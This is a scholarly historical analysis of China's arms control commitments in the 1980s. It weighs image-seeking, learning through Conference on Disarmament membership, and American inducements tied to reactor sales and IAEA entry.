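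These debates did not produce a treaty in the 1980s either. In July 1985 Sri Lanka's foreign minister, Shahul Hameed, told members that no disarmament agreement had emerged in six years, according to the Conference on Disarmament's *Final Record of the Three Hundred and Seventeenth Plenary Meeting* (1985). He blamed US-Soviet antagonism. The chemical weapons convention was not ready until 1992. China therefore had no finished agreement from the Conference to accept or refuse during its first twelve years in Geneva, so its membership alone is poor evidence of what it would have accepted.

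Membership did give China an audience. In June 1985 its delegation circulated extracts from speeches by Deng Xiaoping and the party leader Hu Yaobang as an official document, the United Nations' *Letter dated 85/06/25 addressed to the President of the Conference on Disarmament* (1985). In his speech, on 4 June, Deng had announced that China would cut its army by a million men. He wanted a leaner force and more money for the economy, and would very likely have made the cut without the Conference. In Geneva, China could also present it as a contribution to disarmament. The sceptics are right that China used the announcement for its image, but it did carry out the reduction.

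### The proposal to cut by half

China's best-known initiative of the decade came in New York on 11 June 1982, when Foreign Minister Huang Hua addressed the General Assembly's second special session on disarmament. The CIA's *China at the UN*, written before the session, predicted that Beijing would use its independent position to distinguish itself from the superpowers and win favour in the third world, while remaining highly sceptical about disarmament talks. Huang did spend several minutes accusing one superpower of bad faith, comparing its peace proposals to a swindler's respectable front.

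The rest of his speech, in the United Nations' *8th Plenary Meeting* (1982), set out a sequence. All nuclear states would first agree not to use nuclear weapons. Until they did, each should promise never to use them first, and never to use them at all against non-nuclear states or nuclear-free zones. The Soviet Union and the United States would then stop testing, improving and manufacturing nuclear weapons, and cut all types of weapons and delivery vehicles by 50 per cent. After that, the other nuclear states would also stop, and reduce their arsenals according to an agreed scale. Conventional disarmament would proceed at the same time, and the agreements would include strict international verification, with sanctions for violators.

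Huang justified this order by arguing that states built and deployed nuclear weapons for possible use, so a promise not to use them would reduce the danger at once. But a promise could not rule out use while the weapons existed, so reductions had to follow. He rejected equal and simultaneous cuts because countries differed in size and strength, and he thought the threat of war would recede only if the two strongest made cuts first.

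The figure of one half was a real concession. In February 1980 Zhang had wanted the superpowers to reduce until the gap between them and the other nuclear states was as small as possible. Speakers at the meeting Huang addressed put the number of warheads in the world at 40,000 to 50,000, nearly all of them American or Soviet. Halving even the lower figure would have left the two superpowers with about 10,000 each on average. *Prospects for Chinese Nuclear Force Modernization* (Johnston 1996) uses a rough estimate of 300 strategic warheads for China. Huang was therefore offering to stop production and begin reductions while each superpower still had some thirty times as many weapons as China. The German sinologist Oskar Weggel took the change seriously at the time, describing it in *Von Maximalforderungen zum Gradualismus* (1982) as a move from maximal demands to gradualism.

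The offer still carried little risk for China. Washington and Moscow were to open talks on strategic arms at the end of that month, and neither intended to stop improving its weapons. If any part of the condition went unmet, China would be released from its pledge. Britain and France also had to take part, because Huang pledged that China would act together with all the other nuclear states. He set precise terms for the superpowers but left everyone else's reductions to a scale still to be negotiated. His general plan had the other nuclear states stop testing, but when he committed the Chinese government by name, he mentioned only development and production. The omission may be an accident of drafting or translation.

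China did receive some credit. The Philippine delegate, speaking just before Huang, praised China for taking the lead in renouncing first use. The distinction was short-lived, since the Soviet Union made its own no-first-use pledge at the same session four days later.

By the mid-1980s China had also dropped the number. Its diplomats at the UN were asking the superpowers to stop testing and making nuclear weapons and to reduce their stocks "drastically", with corresponding measures to follow. Without a set figure, only Beijing could judge whether the reductions were large enough.

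The timing suggests that China may have dropped its fixed threshold to avoid later embarrassment. In November 1985 Reagan and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, endorsed the principle of 50 per cent cuts in nuclear arms, and in July 1991 their two countries signed the START treaty on long-range weapons. Other states might eventually have used the threshold to argue that China's turn had come. But START required cuts well short of half, left shorter-range weapons alone and did not stop either side from modernising. The superpowers had not met Huang's terms by 1991, so China could have kept the threshold throughout the period without having to act on it.

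### A cost test for the agreements

The agreements China joined are a more direct test of this view than its proposals, because one can compare what each agreement prohibited or required with what China was doing or planning to do.

| Agreement and date China joined | What it prohibited or required | What China was doing or planning | Likely cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional weapons convention, 1982 | No undetectable fragments; limits on mines, booby traps and incendiary weapons | Laying mines on the Vietnamese border | Small limits on a current practice |
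| Antarctic Treaty, 1983 | No military bases or nuclear explosions in Antarctica | Planning a research station, opened in 1985 | None |
| Outer Space Treaty, 1983 | No nuclear weapons in orbit | No known plans for such weapons; ballistic missiles stayed legal | None |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1984 | No development, production or stockpiling | Denied having any programme | Unknown |
| South Pacific protocols, 1988 | No nuclear use or threats against members; no tests in the zone | Testing only in Xinjiang; had already renounced such use | None at the time |
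| Safeguards agreement, 1989 | Inspections at listed civilian plants | Choosing which plants to list | Small, and under China's control |
| Physical protection convention, 1989 | Guarding nuclear material in international transport; prosecuting or extraditing thieves | Trading in nuclear material | Administrative |
| Seabed Treaty, 1991 | No nuclear weapons fixed to the ocean floor | No known plans for any; missile submarines stayed legal | None |

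The conventional weapons convention came closest to limiting something that China's armed forces were doing. China and Vietnam fought a war in 1979 and kept clashing along their border through the 1980s, and both armies laid mines in large numbers. The convention's protocol on mines allowed their use but banned indiscriminate use and required armies to record the location of planned minefields. Even these rules had little legal force on that border, because the convention binds its parties only in their relations with one another, and Vietnam signed it but did not ratify it. When China signed, it complained that the convention had no means of checking violations and that the mines protocol was too lenient towards aggressors, but asking for a stricter treaty did not oblige China to do anything.

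The public record does not show whether the biological weapons treaty, which has no inspections, required China to give up anything. If China had no such weapons, as it maintained, it gave up nothing. In the 1990s, American officials suspected that China had kept an offensive programme from before its accession, an accusation Beijing called groundless. If the Americans were right, the treaty obliged China to destroy something it valued, but China did not comply and so gave up nothing in that case either.

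The South Pacific protocols did not require China to change its existing practice. They forbid nuclear explosions in the nuclear-free zone, and China had never carried one out there. They do not forbid missile flights such as the one in May 1980, when China fired a long-range missile to a target area south of the equator, in waters that later became part of the zone.

China's clearest commitment to something it was already doing was a public pledge rather than a treaty. On 21 March 1986 Premier Zhao Ziyang announced that China would conduct no more nuclear tests in the atmosphere. Its last atmospheric test had been on 16 October 1980, and it had tested only underground since then. The pledge addressed foreign complaints about fallout and brought Chinese practice into line with the Partial Test Ban Treaty without requiring China to join it. The weapons programme continued as before. Zhao did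 give up an option, because atmospheric tests are quicker to arrange and reveal some weapon effects that underground tests do not, but this mattered only if China expected to want such tests again.

The sceptics are therefore right about most of this list. Four of the eight agreements required no identifiable sacrifice from China when it joined, and the others required little or none that can be shown. The implications for China's motives are less clear. The United States and the Soviet Union had also agreed to keep nuclear weapons off the seabed and out of orbit when neither much wanted to put them there. Governments usually sign agreements they can accept, and one that gives up little by joining a treaty may sincerely support it, want applause, or both.

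The small obligations also do not explain why China joined when it did, because the treaties on outer space and the seabed would have required just as little of it in the 1970s. The benefits of joining must have looked larger in the 1980s. Huang gave one reason in his 1982 speech, saying that China needed a long period of peace and stability to complete its modernisation by the end of the century. Johnston's account gives another, that the superpowers were negotiating about weapons that mattered to China. Either reason gives China's reputation more practical value than it had under Mao, and the image explanation needs a reason of this kind to account for the change.

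### Benefiting from other states' restraint

Free-riding is a more serious charge than signing cheap treaties, and it requires some restraint by other states for China to have gained from.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of December 1987 is the best example. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. This removed the Soviet SS-20 missiles in Asia that could reach China. An earlier formula would have let Moscow keep a hundred warheads there. China had no obligations under the treaty and kept its own missiles of similar range, which made up most of its land-based nuclear force. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 had similarly helped China by limiting Soviet and American missile defences, which preserved the ability of a small Chinese force to retaliate.

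The charge that China was free-riding on superpower restraint is weaker for most of the period before 1987, because the two superpowers were not exercising restraint. The Irish prime minister told the special session in 1982 that they had three times as many strategic warheads as in 1970.

On the separate question of whether China restrained itself, Johnston judged in his 1996 article that it had the technical capacity to make its nuclear force two or three times larger, and that neither its doctrine, its resources nor its arms control preferences prevented further modernisation. He also noted that Chinese officials spoke differently to different audiences. They denounced the concept of deterrence at the Conference on Disarmament, but an internal military study of 1993 said that capitalist and socialist states both relied on it. This evidence comes from just after the period and cannot prove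 what officials believed in 1982, but it is a reason not to treat Chinese speeches in Geneva as a guide to military planning.

Gallagher answers the free-riding charge by questioning the standard behind it. In her account, Americans value numerical limits, detailed verification and openness about forces, while Chinese leaders have emphasised declarations of intent, rules of behaviour and self-restraint more. By the Chinese standard, a promise never to use nuclear weapons first and a deliberately small arsenal contribute to security. She points out that China kept its military spending at about 2 per cent of a fast-growing economy for three decades, though it could have afforded a larger nuclear force.

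Her point about the arsenal has some force, since neither superpower showed comparable restraint, but it is a better answer to the charge that China was irresponsible than to the charge that it was a free rider. China kept its force small for its own reasons and could enlarge it without breaking any agreement or asking anyone's consent. A treaty limit would have taken that freedom away, and China accepted none on the size of its force in these years.

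### How cheap commitments can become expensive

A promise that requires no change from a government when it is made may still restrict that government later. In 1974 the International Court of Justice, the UN's highest court, ruled on cases that Australia and New Zealand had brought over French nuclear tests in the Pacific. It held that French leaders' public statements that their atmospheric tests would end were legally binding on France, even though they were made outside any treaty. Zhao's 1986 announcement was very similar. Other states would have found it hard to sue China, which did not accept the court's compulsory jurisdiction, but a return to atmospheric testing would have exposed China to the accusation that it was violating international law as well as breaking a promise.

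Some Chinese officers did come to see China's promises about nuclear use as a burden. When China pledged no first use in 1964, it had no force with which to strike first. Johnston cites Chinese military writings from 1989 onwards that hint that the pledge might cause problems for deterrence. A 1993 book discussed how the pledge, together with China's assurances to non-nuclear states, might make it harder to deter attacks with advanced conventional weapons. By then China had given such assurances in the protocols for Latin America and the South Pacific, and it kept them. The leaders of 1964 could not have foreseen precision weapons, so they did not knowingly accept this burden, but their successors inherited it.

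Other governments can also quote a state's public positions back at it. In 1980 Zhang had called for chemical disarmament with inspections, so China could not easily oppose inspections in principle once a draft treaty took shape. American and Soviet diplomats had drafted the Seabed Treaty together before presenting it to others, so once China acceded, it could also no longer argue that a treaty was unacceptable because the superpowers had written it. To take part in the Geneva conference, China also had to train diplomats and technical staff, who acquired a professional interest in the work.

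These pressures depend on a government's concern for its reputation, because the agreements of the 1980s had few inspectors and no effective courts. The sceptics say this concern is why China joined the Conference. If they are right, other governments gained some influence over Beijing for as long as it wanted their good opinion. That influence would have been weak on any matter Chinese leaders thought vital to defence, and China's refusal to discuss a test ban in 1982 suggests that they saw nuclear testing as such a matter.

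### What a knowingly accepted cost would look like

To refute the sceptical view, a historian would need evidence that Chinese leaders knew a commitment would make them give up something they valued and made it anyway. A promise to end atmospheric testing in 1979, when China still had such tests ahead of it, would have been much stronger evidence than the promise it made in 1986. Records of an argument inside the government would be better still, for instance if they showed that the leadership had signed an agreement over the objections of the armed forces or the weapons laboratories. A cancelled test or a refused sale would also count if documents showed that the agreement was the reason, rather than a shortage of money or a technical failure.

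The public record of China's conduct in Geneva contains almost no evidence that China made sacrifices for arms control. The safeguards agreement brought foreign inspectors into Chinese plants, but China chose the plants. The chemical weapons proposals could have required sacrifices, but there was no treaty in these years to test them. This gap in the record is not strong evidence that China never made any, because officials would have discussed them in private and the Chinese government has not opened the relevant archives. Johnston acknowledges that even the restricted military writings he collected may not reflect what officials were writing at classified levels.

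## The view that membership taught China arms control

The sceptics judge China's membership by what China gave up, while other scholars have looked at the people who did the work. These scholars argue that China may well have joined the Conference on Disarmament (CD) for prestige, but the diplomats, officers and scientists it sent there had to learn about arms control to take part, and they brought that knowledge back to Beijing. If this is right, a government can join for its image and find some years later that its own officials want more from membership than prestige.

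### Learning, adaptation and imitation

In 1987, Johnston traced China's new interest in Geneva to self-interest. He put the question of whether China had learned or merely adapted in the title of a later article, *Learning Versus Adaptation* (1996). A government that merely adapts may still think that arms control is a trap laid by stronger powers, but calculate that it can protect itself better by joining the negotiations. A government that learns changes its beliefs about arms control, and might conclude, for instance, that the spread of nuclear weapons endangers it even when a friend acquires them. The two governments may cast the same votes for years, but if circumstances change, the one that merely adapted has no reason to keep a promise that no longer serves its interests.

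Johnston (2007), in *Social States*, then asked how membership could change what officials do. The book covers 1980 to 2000, and in it he tries to explain why governments sometimes cooperate when doing so does not serve their material power. He distinguishes three processes, which he calls mimicking, social influence and persuasion.

In mimicking, a newcomer to an institution does not know how to behave and copies those who seem to know. If other delegations submit working papers, it does too, and if they have ambassadors who deal only with disarmament, it appoints one. The newcomer need not agree with the institution's purpose, but copying leaves it with offices, files and habits that make some later choices easier than others.

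Through social influence, officials may go along with a measure they privately think is wrong because they want the approval of the group they sit with and dislike being the only ones to object. This is close to the image explanation, and outsiders often cannot tell the two apart. A sceptic would say that China wanted a good reputation to trade for technology or influence, whereas Johnston treats the desire for approval and the fear of embarrassment as motives in their own right.

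Of the three, only persuasion is learning in the strict sense. Officials find an argument convincing and want something different afterwards, whether or not anyone is watching.

Johnston concludes that Chinese officials after Mao accepted more cooperative and more self-constraining commitments because of their growing contact with others in security institutions. China is a hard test of this theory because its diplomats had firmly rejected superpower arms control in the 1970s. But much of his evidence comes from after 1992. He studied the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, and two forums that began in 1994, the negotiations on a comprehensive test ban and the ASEAN Regional Forum, a security dialogue among Asian and Pacific governments. For the years before China joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the evidence comes mainly from the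 Conference on Disarmament, where imitation is easier to see than persuasion or social influence.

### How Geneva created specialists

Delegations needed a national position on every item on the Geneva agenda. To influence the chemical weapons talks, a delegation had to know which chemicals a treaty should cover and what an inspector could learn from visiting a factory. When China took its seat, its Foreign Ministry still followed arms control through the division that dealt with the UN Security Council.

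According to Medeiros, who interviewed Chinese officials and scholars in 2000 and 2001, the ministry set up a separate disarmament division in its department of international organisations in 1982. Its five officials knew the UN in general but were not arms control specialists. The ministry also placed small teams to work on arms control in its missions in Geneva and New York. These teams followed the debates and sent other countries' working papers to Beijing.

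In 1983 the ministry created the post of ambassador for disarmament affairs, which gave China's representative the same standing as those of other states. The first ambassador, Qian Jiadong, had no experience of arms control, but he had been a secretary to the former premier Zhou Enlai, and senior political and military leaders trusted him. China seems to have been imitating other states when it created the post, but the choice of Qian suggests that the leadership cared more about controlling what China said in Geneva than about expertise.

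The diplomats needed technical help, so they turned to the China Defence Science and Technology Information Centre, which studied foreign weapons for the commission in charge of the defence industry. The centre formed an arms control working group of three to five people in 1983 and began rotating its staff through the Geneva delegation. In 1986 one of them, Liu Huaqiu, founded a formal arms control programme at the centre.

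From about 1982 the intelligence department of the army's General Staff also posted officers to the delegation, at first so that they could learn the subject, and they wrote analyses for senior commanders. More than twenty had been posted to Geneva by 2002. In 1986 an institute attached to the department published China's first openly available book on arms control, a handbook whose four editors had all spent time at the CD since 1983. Pan Zhenqiang of the National Defence University served on the delegation in 1982 and spent a year at Stanford University around the same time. He then made arms control part of his institute's research, and later argued in print that the subject mattered to the army and to China's security.

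These people worked in bureaucracies that seldom shared information, and they also got to know one another in Geneva. A retired diplomat told Medeiros that his first trip to the CD was also the first time he met officials from the defence industry and the army who worked on arms control. In October 1986 more than fifty specialists gathered at the seaside resort of Beidaihe for China's first large conference on the subject. They discussed the US-Soviet arms race, the American missile defence programme and the organisation of their own field. Nobody from the nuclear weapons laboratories or the missile industry presented a paper.

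The weapons scientists joined in the late 1980s, largely through meetings with foreigners. In 1988 the Beijing institute that designs and models nuclear weapons helped organise an arms control seminar with an international school based in Rome. Fifty-eight Chinese and eight foreigners attended. The MacArthur Foundation, an American charity, helped pay for it after the Princeton physicist Frank von Hippel helped the institute apply for the grant. The US National Academy of Sciences began a separate series of talks that year with eight Chinese experts, and twenty-eight attended the third meeting, in 1992. The Chinese participants met among themselves to prepare, and these meetings grew into a regular discussion group on arms control. In 1990 the weapons laboratories started master's and doctoral programmes in the physics of arms control.

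By then many people owed their posts, publications or foreign travel to China's involvement in arms control. According to the learning view, such people come to want the involvement to continue. This is plausible, since most bureaucracies behave this way, but it is the least documented step in the argument. Medeiros can show that the offices existed and that careers followed, but he has no minutes of a meeting at which a specialist pressed for a treaty that his superiors did not want.

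### Sha Zukang's career

The closest thing to such a record comes from Sha Zukang, who began as a generalist. He worked as a translator and ambassador's assistant in Sri Lanka from the end of 1973, moved to India in 1980 and entered the disarmament field in 1985. Li Changhe directed the ministry's division at the time, and Sha soon became his deputy. Both men and their colleague Hu Xiaodi were among China's top arms control officials in the 1990s, so the small office of 1982 did supply the next generation of negotiators. Sha became ambassador for disarmament affairs in Geneva and China's chief negotiator in the test-ban talks. In 1997 the ministry expanded the division from fifteen diplomats into a department of about forty.

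Arms control diplomats were a small circle, and Sha formed lasting friendships among them. He had met Jayantha Dhanapala, a Sri Lankan official, in Colombo in the 1970s. Dhanapala later became Sri Lanka's ambassador to the CD and in 1995 presided over the New York conference that had to decide whether to extend the NPT indefinitely or for a fixed period.

In Heilmann's *Oral History Interview with Sha Zukang* (2016), Sha said he had worked with American diplomats for almost three years towards an indefinite extension and assumed that his government agreed. By his account, officials in Beijing decided shortly before that conference to support only twenty-five years. Sha, who led the delegation in practice, learned of this when he was about to begin, and he persuaded his colleagues and superiors to reverse the decision.

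Sha gave three arguments against opposing indefinite extension. First, many of its sponsors were poor developing states on excellent terms with China, and it would be politically wrong to oppose them. Second, the sponsors were already a majority, so China could not change the outcome. Third, a fixed term would encourage other states to spend twenty-five years preparing to acquire nuclear weapons legally, when proliferation was in nobody's interest. The first two arguments are about China's standing and the third is about security. Sha also said he felt he owed an explanation to the people he had worked with, which is the kind of pressure Johnston calls social influence.

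Sha's story supports the learning view better than any organisation chart, because in it a man trained by the system changed a national decision. But Sha was describing his own success twenty-one years later, and elsewhere in the interview he misdates China's entry into both the NPT and the IAEA. The events also took place three years after China joined the NPT. If his account is accurate, the government had overruled its leading specialist without telling him, so the specialists' influence was far from secure even in 1995.

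Sha also said that Americans had taught China for years that the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences was the cornerstone of nuclear disarmament, and had then abandoned it. Chinese diplomats had dismissed such superpower agreements in the 1970s. Sha may have come to believe in the treaty, or he may have found it a useful argument against an American missile shield that threatened China's small nuclear force, and his remark does not show which.

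### What the new offices prove

A government can create all these posts without changing its beliefs. Expertise helps a state cooperate, but it also helps it bargain, delay or find loopholes in an agreement. In 1991 a group of Chinese aerospace exporters formed a research network that studied foreign arms markets and the Missile Technology Control Regime, an arrangement among supplier countries to restrict missile sales. According to Medeiros, the network did much of this work to establish what the rules would forbid, so that the companies could export as much as possible.

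The army officers in Geneva came from an intelligence department, and some in the army valued arms control research because it involved following the nuclear competition between the United States and the Soviet Union.

China's dealings with the IAEA, which inspects nuclear plants, don't fit the argument well. The Ministry of Nuclear Industry ran them, not diplomats bringing home lessons from Geneva, as the argument would suggest. The ministry's specialists began to study safeguards and export controls in the mid-1980s, when China had joined the agency and was negotiating nuclear cooperation with the United States, France and Britain. They too gained expertise through membership, but they had a commercial reason to do so.

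Sha's recollections partly support the learning view. He said Chinese officials were at first very suspicious of the IAEA and saw it as a watchdog for the developed countries, but warmed to it because it helped China's nuclear industry meet technical standards. Membership contributed to this change of belief, though more through practical assistance than through debate.

The order of events is a more serious difficulty. China signed the conventional weapons convention in September 1981, before the disarmament division existed. By the end of 1984, when the division was two years old and the weapons laboratories had not yet begun to study arms control, China had joined the IAEA and four of the eight agreements it accepted between 1981 and 1991. Specialists cannot have persuaded the leadership to take steps it took before they were in place. Deng Xiaoping's decision to open the country to the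 outside world better explains these early accessions, and it also explains why Chinese delegates were in Geneva. Sha himself said that China's approach changed when Deng came to power.

Learning is a more plausible explanation for the late 1980s and after. Officials who had spent a year at Stanford told Medeiros that the year was their real introduction to Western thinking on arms control. He also reports that the American physicist Richard Garwin's arguments about the dangers of proliferation apparently helped win the weapons designers' support for joining the NPT. Medeiros acknowledges that such influence is hard to document and that most of his evidence is coincidences in timing and participants' memories. American scientists also told their Chinese colleagues that the Soviet Union had gained little from using nuclear explosions for civil engineering, but China still insisted on a right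 to such explosions until the last months of the test-ban talks in 1996.

Much of this persuasion took place at unofficial meetings with Americans, which China could have attended without belonging to the CD. Medeiros still ranks participation in the CD and the UN far above the American exchanges as a cause of the community's growth, because participation created the need for specialists. His evidence is therefore stronger for the claim that membership built China's expertise than for the claim that it changed China's beliefs.

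Gallagher rejects the second claim, at least in its usual form. She argues that progress came when Chinese leaders believed that the United States and other nuclear powers were moving towards China's own ideas, not because Chinese officials and experts learned to think about arms control as Americans do. The late 1980s fit her account, since the United States and the Soviet Union had begun to destroy missiles. Sha, too, cited the agreements between the superpowers and their military blocs as a reason China changed its position on the NPT.

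Wu Riqiang, a Chinese scholar at Tsinghua University, partly supports the learning view. In *Why Isn't China Interested in Nuclear Risk Reduction?*, Wu (2025) credits the unofficial dialogues held since the mid-1980s with training young scholars and building China's arms control community. But he writes that China still has to change its core belief that arms control is a way for stronger powers to restrain it. In *Keeping Pace with the Times* (2025), he describes a Chinese tradition that puts military modernisation and secrecy ahead of reassuring rivals. If he is right, some forty years of contact have trained Chinese experts but have not changed what China's leaders think arms control is for.

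Wu, however, is writing about measures to reduce the risk of war between nuclear powers, and a government can learn about one subject before another. It can decide that the spread of nuclear weapons is dangerous without accepting limits on its own forces. Chinese views changed most on proliferation. In 1979 Deng still denied that the superpowers had any right to object to new nuclear states. By 1995 a Chinese ambassador could win an argument among his colleagues partly by calling proliferation a danger to everyone.

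### Which predictions the record can test

The explanations differ most clearly in what they predict once a commitment becomes costly.

| Explanation | What China should do when a commitment becomes costly | Record before 1992 |
|---|---|---|
| Image and adaptation | Keep it only while the audience matters, or interpret it narrowly | Few costly commitments to judge by |
| Imitation | Keep the offices and routines; no prediction about sacrifices | Fits the new division, ambassador and working papers |
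| Social influence | Accept some cost to avoid isolation, despite private objections | China stayed away from the 1982 test-ban group |
| Persuasion | Keep it even unobserved, with specialists defending it in Beijing | Internal debates mostly closed to historians |

China's boycott of the test-ban group in 1982 counts equally against the social influence and image explanations. China had been a member for only two years, so a defender of the learning view can reply that it had not had enough time to learn. Social influence and learning would both predict China's later offer to join a test-ban committee, but so would adaptation, because the offer did not require China to give anything up at the time.

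Persuasion also implies that officials will say much the same in private as in public. The little evidence available suggests that Chinese officials did not. Johnston found a gap between Chinese speeches on deterrence in Geneva and an internal military study. The papers from the Beidaihe conference went to a restricted readership in 1987 under the title *The International Arms Control Struggle and China*. "Struggle" was a stock word in Communist Party writing, so the title alone is weak evidence, but it hardly suggests that the specialists saw arms control as a common enterprise.

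The crackdown on the Tiananmen protests in June 1989 might have tested this view, because Western governments turned against China and it could expect less praise for cooperating. China stayed in the CD, and its weapons scientists met foreign experts again at the Beijing seminar in 1990. Specialists with a stake in these contacts would have wanted them to continue, but a government that needed to repair its reputation would have wanted the same. Gill and Medeiros, in *Foreign and Domestic Influences on China's Arms Control and Nonproliferation Policies*, favor the explanation based on reputation and link China's more constructive policy of the early 1990s to its diplomatic offensive after Tiananmen.

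They also identify the test-ban treaty of 1996 as the first multilateral agreement in which China accepted a verifiable cap on its weapons capabilities. In their account, China signed mainly because of international pressure, despite deep reservations among its military scientists, some of whom had been meeting American colleagues for eight years. This resembles social influence much more than persuasion. Before 1992, China's more demanding promises concerned what it sold abroad, above all nuclear materials and equipment. The ministry that dealt with those exports was also trying to buy reactors from the governments that wanted these promises.

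## The view that outside inducements brought China in: the IAEA and American reactors, 1981 to 1989

In the early 1980s China wanted to buy American power reactors. US law barred companies from selling them until the two governments had concluded a nuclear cooperation agreement, and Washington would not conclude one while China exported nuclear material without safeguards. China joined the IAEA and made its first promises about nuclear exports during the reactor negotiations. If it made those promises in order to get the reactors, they can be explained without assuming that it wanted international approval or had changed its beliefs.

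### Medeiros's model

Medeiros makes the fullest case for this view. In his thesis, which covers 1980 to 2001 and draws on more than seventy interviews in China and the United States, he treats US policy as the main cause of change in Chinese non-proliferation policy. American governments offered economic and political incentives, such as access to reactors and the prospect of better relations. They also used penalties, such as trade sanctions, formal protests and public condemnation.

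In Medeiros's model, how well these tools work depends on three conditions inside China. Chinese leaders must accept the norm, in this case that nuclear weapons should not spread. The government needs the administrative capacity to keep its promises, which means export laws, officials to enforce them, and companies without strong reasons to evade them. China's foreign policy priorities must also favour agreement, which depends on how much Beijing values good relations with Washington compared with its ties to a country such as Pakistan.

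Medeiros rates China's acceptance of the norm from 1981 to 1985 as weak and its capacity to control exports as nonexistent. China's foreign policy goals conflicted, because it wanted both closer relations with the United States and a strong Pakistan next to India. A government in that position would probably make general promises to Washington and then have trouble keeping them.

He also grades American influence as major where a change would probably not have happened without it, and as supportive where it sped up or deepened a change already under way.

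The model is hard to test, as Medeiros partly concedes. He cannot measure the size of an American inducement from the public record or match it to the size of the Chinese response, and he accepts that some changes had several causes. He also does not say in advance how unfavourable the three conditions must be before American pressure fails, so the model can be made to fit almost any outcome afterwards. The order of events and the content of the promises are better tests of his argument.

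### What China hoped to gain

Deng Xiaoping's economic plan called for quadrupling national output in twenty years, but an energy shortage was already leaving factories idle. The government wanted 10,000 megawatts of nuclear power by 2000, which would also free more oil for export. *U.S.-China Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (Kan and Holt 2007), a history by two analysts at the US Congressional Research Service, reports that the planned nuclear capacity would have been about 5 per cent of China's electrical capacity and that estimates of the value of the foreign orders ranged from $10 billion to $20 billion.

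French, West German, Japanese and Soviet suppliers were competing for the work. American technology was especially attractive because most reactor designs outside the Soviet Union derived from it. American companies had also transferred complete plans and manufacturing technology to other countries, which appealed to China because it eventually wanted to build its own reactors from imported designs.

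China's nuclear industry had its own need for civilian work. By the late 1970s it employed between 100,000 and 150,000 people, almost all of them in military programmes, and the government could no longer easily afford them. Officials told the industry to shift from 80 per cent military work to 80 per cent civilian work. Its plants were specialised, secretive and often dangerous, so it needed foreign equipment and management methods to make the change.

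An agreement also had political value. In August 1982 China and the United States had issued a joint communiqué that temporarily settled a serious quarrel over American arms sales to Taiwan, and cooperation in a field as sensitive as nuclear technology would show that relations had recovered. Chinese leaders, especially military officials, also hoped an agreement would lead Washington to relax other restrictions on technology exports.

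The United States also had reasons to want a deal. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania, Westinghouse and General Electric had little prospect of new orders at home and were eager to sell to China. American negotiators were therefore under commercial pressure to reach an agreement while also trying to improve Chinese behaviour.

### The empty place in Vienna

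Beijing could have sought a place in the IAEA long before the reactor talks. Taiwan left the agency in 1971, the year it lost China's UN seat, but the People's Republic did not apply until 1983. According to *IAEA*, a page by Taiwan's nuclear regulator, the Nuclear Safety Commission, a 1964 agreement between the agency, Taipei and Washington provided for inspections on the island, and cooperation on inspections has continued.

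For most of that time the IAEA had little to offer China. China had no civilian nuclear power programme to assist, and it condemned the Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose inspections the agency carried out. When China and the United States opened full diplomatic relations in 1979, China's entire nuclear industry still served military purposes.

China joined the disarmament talks in Geneva in 1980 but did not enter the IAEA until four years later, which is some evidence for the inducement view. If China had simply wanted to appear cooperative, it could have joined both bodies in 1980. By 1983 it had developed a serious plan to buy foreign reactors, and the governments selling them expected their customers to belong to the agency. But the plan would have made the IAEA more useful to China even without foreign pressure, because members could receive technical help with safety and operation.

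### From the stalled talks to Zhao's toast

The reactor talks began in the autumn of 1981. They soon ran into trouble over China's exports of nuclear material to countries with suspected weapons programmes and its refusal to place them under international safeguards. The United States suspended the talks in August 1982.

When Secretary of State George Shultz visited Beijing in February 1983, American businessmen there asked why their government would not license Westinghouse to build power stations in China. Shultz told them that the rules reflected a deep concern about the spread of nuclear weapons technology, and that he took this concern seriously. He invited Chinese officials to the United States to discuss both the reactors and the exports. Talks resumed that July, and the two sides held five rounds by the following April. According to an American summary quoted by Medeiros, the US delegation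 said in every round that an agreement depended on shared non-proliferation principles.

China applied to join the IAEA on 5 September 1983, according to a memorandum from Romania in the IAEA's *Application for Membership of the Agency* (1983). This was two months after the talks resumed. The agency's board found that China was able and willing to carry out a member's obligations, and the General Conference approved the application on 11 October. Venezuela's delegate told the conference that China's entry would strengthen the agency and hoped that China would soon take a permanent place on the board, according to the record of the debate (IAEA 1983). China's membership began on 1 January 1984.

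Around the time of its admission, China made what its officials called a three-part pledge. In Medeiros's summary, its nuclear exports would be "exclusively for peaceful purposes", buyers would need Chinese approval to transfer them to a third country, and IAEA safeguards would apply to all of them. In 1982 China had refused to promise such safeguards.

This pledge is the best evidence that the United States influenced China, because IAEA membership did not require it. The CIA's *China: Nuclear Export Policies and Practices Since 1 January 1984* (1985), a secret assessment written two years after China joined, makes this point. It attributes China's entry to a desire to limit sharp criticism of its exports and to improve its chances of obtaining American nuclear technology. This combines the image and inducement explanations. The chronology does not separate them, and criticism of the exports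 mattered more to Beijing once it could block a reactor deal.

On 10 January 1984 Premier Zhao Ziyang, the first Chinese head of government to visit the United States, gave a toast at a White House dinner. According to the text published by the Reagan Library (1984), he called the NPT discriminatory and then said that "we do not advocate or encourage nuclear proliferation". He added that China did not engage in proliferation or help other countries develop nuclear weapons.

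Five years earlier, Deng had said the superpowers had no right to stop other countries from acquiring nuclear weapons. Zhao kept China's objection to the treaty but accepted its main purpose, and the Communist Party's newspaper printed his words at home. But he had spoken only in the present tense. When American officials asked about the future, Chinese officials told them privately that China had permanently given up its support for selective proliferation, the Maoist idea that it was good for the right countries to have nuclear weapons.

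### Promises in place of signatures

American control over the fuel was the last obstacle before President Reagan's visit to Beijing that spring. US law required China to get Washington's approval before it enriched or reprocessed nuclear material of American origin. Reprocessing separates plutonium, which can be used in weapons, from used fuel. Beijing regarded the requirement as an infringement of its sovereignty. Under the compromise officials described to the press, China would not enrich or reprocess fuel from American-built reactors without consent, and the United States would not withhold consent to hold back a commercial rival.

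Negotiators initialled the agreement on 30 April 1984 while Reagan watched. American companies could now bid for contracts worth billions of dollars, according to a newspaper report of the ceremony, *Chinese lectured on freedom and God* (Papers Past).

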